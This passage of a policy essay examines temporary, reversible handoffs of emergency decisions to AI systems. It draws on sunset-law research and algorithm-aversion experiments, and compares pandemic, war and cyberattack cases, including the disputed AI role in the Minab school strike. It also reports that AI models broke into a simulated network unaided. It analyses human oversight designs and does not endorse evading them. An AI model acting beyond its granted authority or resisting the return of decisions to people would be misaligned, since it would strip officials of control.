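### Why temporary laws pass more easily

Ordinary legislation offers more direct evidence about expiry dates. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills from the 2007–2008 US Congress. They estimated that adding a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of becoming law by 60 percent on average, and by about 20 percent for the bills that had one. The lower figure is more relevant because the sponsors of those bills chose to include the clause.

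Sponsors may add a sunset clause because a bill already seems unlikely to pass, which would hide the clause's effect. To get around this, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had, assuming that it influences the choice of a sunset clause but has no other connection with the bill's success. This is a strong assumption, since legislators with large families may also differ in age or party.

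*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) explains why temporary laws should be easier to pass. Suppose a law brings a company a benefit of 1 a year, and the company values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the one before. A permanent law is then worth 10 to the company today, but a three-year law is worth only 2.7. Lobbyists would pay less for the three-year law, so groups that could not afford a permanent law might seek a temporary one. Gersen calls such calculations highly speculative. By the same reasoning, though, an AI supplier that could not win a permanent contract might win a six-month emergency order.

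Official budgets can also make a temporary measure look cheaper than it is. Kysar (2011) points out in *Lasting Legislation* that temporary laws create costs beyond the period covered by the estimates Congress receives. If the bed-placement system cost €20,000 a week, a six-month order would appear in the budget as €520,000, while five years of renewals would cost €5.2 million.

Gersen warns that legislators may also examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. He cites anecdotal evidence that a temporary law is harder to block at first than a permanent one, though easier to get rid of later. These two effects oppose each other, as in the model, and he does not claim to know which is larger.

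Some laws with expiry dates are renewed, and others lapse. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring, and even made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Quandt argues in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that expiry dates are merely symbolic unless lapse is a credible threat and the review is thorough. Officials who judge an AI handoff by the record of ordinary sunset clauses will probably be too hopeful about reversing it, because nobody has to replace a tax break when it lapses, whereas someone would immediately have to take over the AI's decisions.

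### People who could adjust a forecast

People also accept an algorithm more readily if they keep some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict high school students' rankings on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

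In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, 32 percent chose to use a forecasting model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. When they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73 percent did.

An online experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust a model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model. The share rose to 71 percent when people could move each forecast by 10 percentiles, and was still 68 percent when they could move it by only 2. This is worrying for emergency handoffs, because people might support giving decisions to an AI system almost as readily with a token right to overrule it as with a real one.

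Another experiment, with 818 people, suggests that giving people some control at the start can lead them to give up all of it later. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30 percent chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12 percent of those who had to accept them unchanged. Part of the difference may be because the second group made no forecasts of their own, so they never learned how badly they might have done.

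People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust slightly, whether the forecasts come from a person or an algorithm. In a study of 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the right to make small adjustments raised the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who would use an algorithm's from 46 to 69 percent.

These experiments match the argument about reversal only loosely. Adjusting a forecast is different from taking back a whole job after six months, and the participants were not officials handing over public decisions. The model was a statistical formula, and people may react differently to current AI systems. Delegating more also made the participants' forecasts more accurate, because they had been relying on the model too little. They made only 20 forecasts, too few to become dependent on it.

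### The case for delegating anyway

Refusing a useful system also does harm. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, the AI system saved 15 more lives a week than a fully staffed desk, so a ten-week delay would mean 150 more deaths. Officials can be too pessimistic about the chance of return, as well as too hopeful. If the true chance is 90 percent and an official believes it is 50 percent, the region misses an expected gain of 6. Constant warnings about moral hazard could make this mistake more common.

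A ban might not keep AI out either. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Some governments may have bypassed this requirement, although a stricter rule also creates more ways to break the law. A health director with no lawful way to use AI might likewise turn to an ordinary chatbot, with no log of its use and no date by which that use must end.

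Gersen makes a similar case for temporary laws. He argues that politicians will act after a frightening event whatever scholars advise, so it is better for them to make a temporary commitment. His example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government agreed to cover some of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. The market had recovered significantly by the time Congress passed the law, so it may have been unnecessary, but its expiry date at least gave Congress an occasion to reconsider.

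More delegation is also not harmful in itself if people get the decisions back. A region that makes twenty handoffs and ends them all on time is better off than one that makes two and cannot end either. The moral hazard argument is therefore strongest where officials greatly overestimate the chance of getting decisions back. None of these studies compared officials' estimates with the actual chance.

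### Making officials face the real odds

A public register of past handoffs would give officials evidence for estimating the chance that a delegated decision will be returned to people. Each entry would record the level of delegation, the official's estimate, and whether the decision was returned. The register would need a strict definition of return, such as coordinators placing every patient for a month with the system switched off. Otherwise a region could relabel its system as advisory and count the decision as returned.

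One region would have too few handoffs to show much about how often they end. If two of its four had ended, the true rate could be from about 7 to 93 percent, so an official could still believe that 90 percent of handoffs end. If 50 of 100 had ended across the country, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent.

In the model, a minister who expects to leave office ignores 30 of the 40 in losses from a permanent handoff. An upfront charge would change that minister's incentives. It could be set, like an insurance premium, at 30 times the chance that the decision doesn't return. The minister would refuse the handoff at a 50 percent chance of return, when the charge would be 15, but accept it at 90 percent, when the charge would be 3.

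A real treasury could not price the loss so precisely, but it could require the region to fund its exit plan before the system starts. For the bed-placement desk, the region would set aside the €768,000 on the first day instead of collecting it over 13 weeks. The money would also make a return more likely, because it would pay the coordinators while they came back. A poor region that could not set aside the money might have to refuse a system that saves lives, so the national government should be ready to lend it the money.

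The official who wants the system should not estimate the chance that decisions will return to people. Rome had a related rule that a consul could not name himself dictator. Ackerman observes that the consuls therefore had every reason to resist a dictatorship unless Rome really needed one. A health director who brings in an AI system gives up no comparable power and can send coordinators elsewhere. The regional auditor could make the estimate instead, after watching a drill in which people take over the work from the system.

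An auditor might be too cautious, since the public would blame the auditor if the region could not remove a system, but rarely if the region never used one. The register should therefore publish the auditor's errors in both directions, and the elected council should make the final decision. A sudden crisis would leave no time for a drill, so the system could start by only proposing placements, which in the model breaks even at a 50 percent chance of return. It could act alone only after the auditor had put that chance above 75 percent.

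## The designs tried on a pandemic, a war and a cyberattack

If a crisis leaves enough time, an auditor can watch a drill before letting an AI system act alone. Under Ackerman's schedule, the executive has about a week before the legislature must vote. In that week, the bed-placement system would place 3,000 patients. At the pace reported for the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, a targeting system would help strike 7,000 targets. The software that guards US federal networks blocks more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, or about 19 million a week. A vote after seven days could still shape the response for most of an epidemic, but it would come after many cyberattacks had ended.

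### A pandemic

Few decisions in an epidemic have to be made within a minute. A patient can usually wait some hours for a bed, and a ministry has days to decide whether to close schools. Legislatures can still meet. Hungary's met throughout the pandemic, though it let the government extend its decrees without a vote.

The European Commission's emergency coordination centre asked SAPEA what AI could contribute in a crisis. In its December 2025 review, SAPEA found AI strongest at standardised work on large amounts of data, which is typical of frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. AI can give early warnings, estimate damage from satellite images and sort through social media posts. SAPEA thought it less suited to highly varied situations, events without suitable training data, and moral choices.

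A bed-placement system has to forecast how many beds each hospital will have free on a given day. This is a standard task, although records of past patients may be misleading in the first weeks of a new disease. The system also has to make moral choices, such as which of two patients gets the last bed close to home. The region could therefore let it act alone on routine placements but only propose placements when patients compete for a scarce type of bed.

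The review is a year old, and newer models may handle unfamiliar situations much better. But better models won't settle the moral choices, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how far from home to send a patient.

SAPEA also warned that a flood forecasting system that works in one river basin may fail in another with different terrain, sensors or historical records. It therefore declined to give AI tools general maturity scores. Hospitals differ too, so a regulator should authorize a bed-placement system for one region at a time, after testing it on that region's records.

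The region can count deaths and second transfers, so errors show up in the totals within weeks. Some harms are harder to measure. If an elderly patient recovers slowly in a distant hospital because nobody can visit, the reason won't appear in any statistic. SAPEA pointed out that a weather forecast can be compared with an objective truth, whereas questions about human behaviour and vulnerability depend on context.

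People could take over part of the work immediately and the rest within weeks. With 40 coordinators still at the desk, the region could place 27 percent of its patients by hand on the first day. Epidemics also tend to come in waves, and the lulls between them are a good time to practise working without the system.

The region could combine most of the designs. On the first day, it opens the protocol, and 40 coordinators approve the system's proposals. In the second week, the council votes on whether to let the system act alone for two months in four of the five districts, while 24 coordinators place patients in the fifth. When the first wave recedes, people take back another district for a month, which gives council members a fresh comparison before they vote again. If occupancy stays low for 14 days, the system's authority to act alone ends without a vote. The protocol can be reopened if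 a new wave comes.

The European data preparedness framework that SAPEA proposes would help here. Agencies would agree before a crisis on how to share data quickly while protecting privacy. The agreement should also require hospitals to report their bed numbers in a form coordinators can read.

Expiry dates, measured thresholds, advance protocols, conditional approval and review all suit a pandemic, because there is time to meet, measure and decide. A renewal vote that requires a larger majority each time suits it only if enough coordinators keep staffing the desk. Approval after use suits it poorly, since there is usually time to ask first. A cap on total placements also fails, because it would be reached at the peak.

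### The war on Iran and the strike on Minab

The time available for a decision in war can range from seconds, when a ship's crew has to stop an incoming missile, to months, when an army that plans to open a war chooses its first targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks that day, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

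That is about one target every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long people spent checking each target, because planners could have approved many before the war began.

On the same day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

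The cause is disputed. President Trump blamed Iran. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI were to blame. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays the officials' account, but its headline goes further than they did.

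Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

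Apart from Trump's, these accounts could all be true. An old record might have listed the school as a military building, Maven might have recommended it as a target based on that record, and an officer might have approved it without knowing the building was now a school. The software would then have worked as designed, and a human would have made the final decision. It is still unknown whether that officer had enough time and information to catch the mistake.

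The Pentagon's inquiry should answer this, but the public has not seen its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, Newsweek reports. If Canada's 360-day deadline had applied from the day of the strike, a public report would be due by 23 February 2027.

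### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update by early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs two senior approvals.

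| Stage | Who must approve | Main things they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment and keeps attacks within an intended time and area. There is a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | The weapon has passed realistic tests. Trained operators can switch its functions off, and engineers can quickly correct its behaviour |

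A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change beyond what the old approval covers. This is stricter than approving a product by name and letting the supplier change what is inside.

Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming missiles or other equipment. The second exemption makes sense because the crew has no time to choose each target.

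Any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no expiry date for this emergency grant and doesn't require anyone to hold the review later. By contrast, Trump's June memorandum told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and it limited exceptions to one year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must also report those exceptions to the president's science and national security advisers.

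Maven probably wouldn't have needed a waiver. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and software that recommends targets to an officer leaves the selection to a person, at least formally. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes that in the Iran war, AI automated or advised on steps before and after the military aimed and fired its weapons. The directive's reviews focus on the weapon, so they can miss an AI system that influences which building the weapon hits.

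The Defense Department official also told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop, but the 2023 text sets a looser standard, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier version neither required a human in the loop nor banned autonomous weapons. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. An officer who spends ten minutes on a target and one who spends four seconds could both claim to meet it.

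Outsiders can't easily know how well the rules work. In 2023 officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

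### An expiry date in a war that has none

Congress authorized military force after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Rozenshtein notes that the authorization is still in effect more than two decades later. An AI system approved "until the end of hostilities" could stay in use as long. But a legislature can end the system's authority while the war continues. For example, it could let a system recommend targets for 30 days. Officers would then choose targets without it unless the legislature voted to renew its authority.

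An enemy might wait until the thirtieth day to attack, but its only advantage would be that its opponent responded more slowly. A lapse in missile defence would be far more dangerous, so those systems should have regular tests and a review instead of a vote that could switch them off.

Going back to human planning would slow the army a great deal. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Maven can do work that once took 2,000. But targeting is easier to return to people than bed placement in one respect, because an army doesn't have to strike 1,000 targets a day, while the region has to find a bed for every patient. Slower strikes might prolong the war or lead to soldiers' deaths, but legislators could reasonably accept that risk in return for better checks.

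The June memorandum also bars AI companies from deciding on their own to withdraw a deployed model from military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This protects the military from suddenly losing a system, but it also removes one of the few outside checks on how commanders use AI, which makes the remaining checks more important.

The best time to check targets is before the first strike, and the side that starts a war can allow time for this because it chooses the day. As with bed placements, a random sample would probably miss a rare mistake. If one record in a list of 1,000 targets is outdated and concerns a school, officers who check 150 at random against recent images have an 85 percent chance of missing it. They should therefore also check every target near a school or hospital.

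Congress has considered putting some limits into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require human judgment in planning attacks, but does not define how much. It would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. That is a good reason to put expiry dates on approvals and waivers, and to review the directive every year, as the June memorandum requires.

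Limits set before the first strike fit war best, together with an expiry date on the AI system's authority. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal might work for choosing targets, since a minority could slow the strikes without disarming the country, but governments often keep their support in wartime, so renewals might still pass. Authority that lasts until peace might never end. Approval after use fails completely, because nobody can undo a missile strike. A mandatory review could work if it had a fixed deadline and reviewers could see the secret information and understand how the software reached its decisions.

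### A cyberattack

Rozenshtein warns that cyber operations can finish in milliseconds, before anyone could oversee them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

Cyber defenders already let software act alone. US federal systems block about 32 connection requests a second under standing authority, without a declared emergency. If one block in 10,000 were a mistake, they would wrongly refuse about 270 connections a day. Most of those users could try again, so people tolerate the errors.

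During an attack, officials may want the same software to take more drastic steps. A hospital could decide in advance which steps to allow, as in this invented example.

| Action | How easily people can undo it | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Block one connection | Within seconds | The system may always act alone |
| Isolate one computer | Within minutes | The system may act alone, and a technician checks within an hour |
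| Disconnect the whole hospital | Within minutes, but patients may already have suffered | The system may act alone during an attack, and two managers must confirm within 15 minutes |
| Attack the intruder's computers | Often impossible | The system may never do this alone |

Only limits like these can restrain the system in time, because a legislature, judge or minister would act after the event. The protocol for bed placement needs two people to open it, which is too slow during a cyberattack. The hospital could let software open the protocol when it detects an attack, and require two people to keep it open.

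If nobody confirms the disconnection within 15 minutes, the system could keep the computers that show signs of infection isolated and reconnect the rest. It should not reconnect everything, because the intruder may still be inside. An expiry period this short can still work, because people may be quick enough to end a defence even if they are too slow to start it.

A narrow scope also protects against trickery, because an attacker gains less from fooling a system that can take fewer drastic actions. For example, an attacker who learns what makes the system disconnect a hospital could trigger the disconnection deliberately.

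Directive 3000.09 does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so US military software that attacked an intruder's computers would not need the directive's two senior approvals. The ban on attacking back would have to come from another source.

Some decisions in a cyberattack are less urgent. The surveillance of networks and payments in Rozenshtein's example may need to begin within hours, but a legislature could meet a week later and decide whether to continue it. An expiry date therefore suits this surveillance much better than it suits blocking.

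Some errors are easier to notice than others. A doctor who can't open a patient's record will complain at once, but an intruder the system missed may go unnoticed for months. An intruder may also erase the logs, so an outside auditor should hold a copy, as in the bed-placement protocol, and keep it on a separate network. Reviewers can later use those records to examine the thousands of actions that nobody could supervise at the time.

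No number of staff could block 32 connections a second by hand, but people can take over the services that depend on the network, as Ukraine's electricity workers did when they restored power manually. A hospital's human fallback capacity in a cyberattack therefore depends more on nurses who can work from paper records than on technicians who can do the software's job.

A regulator can test a cyber defence more freely than a medicine, because testers can attack a copy of the network without hurting anyone. Conditional approval therefore suits cyber defence, as long as testers repeat the attacks whenever stronger models appear. Renewal votes are unsuitable for the power to block attacks, because a lost vote would leave the network open. An end condition based on the threat would never be met, because attacks never stop. Approval after use can work for reversible actions if the approver judges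 the system's rules and a sample of its actions rather than every action.

### The designs compared

The three crises overlap in how fast decisions must be made. A missile defence system has to act almost as fast as a cyber defence, and the monitoring after a cyberattack can wait for a vote, as many measures in an epidemic can. The verdicts below therefore cover one typical decision in each crisis.

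| Design | Pandemic: placing patients | War: recommending targets | Cyberattack: isolating computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Fits: the council can meet in time | Fits: the system's authority can end before the war | Partly fits: it can force regular retests |
| Escalating renewal vote | Partly fits: enough coordinators must stay | Partly fits: wartime majorities may hold | Fails: a minority could switch off the defence |
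| End condition | Fits: hospitals can measure occupancy | Fails: peace may never come | Fails: attacks never stop |
| Break-glass protocol | Fits: the region can test it beforehand | Fits: officers can check targets before the first strike | Fits: its limits apply instantly |
| Approval after use | Poor fit: most patients have left before a refusal | Fails: nobody can undo a strike | Partly fits: people can reconnect a computer |
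| Conditional approval | Fits: the region can compare outcomes | Partly fits: tests can't reproduce a real war | Fits: testers can attack a copy |
| Mandatory review | Fits: people still place some patients for comparison | Partly fits: secrecy can delay it | Fits: an outside auditor holds the logs |
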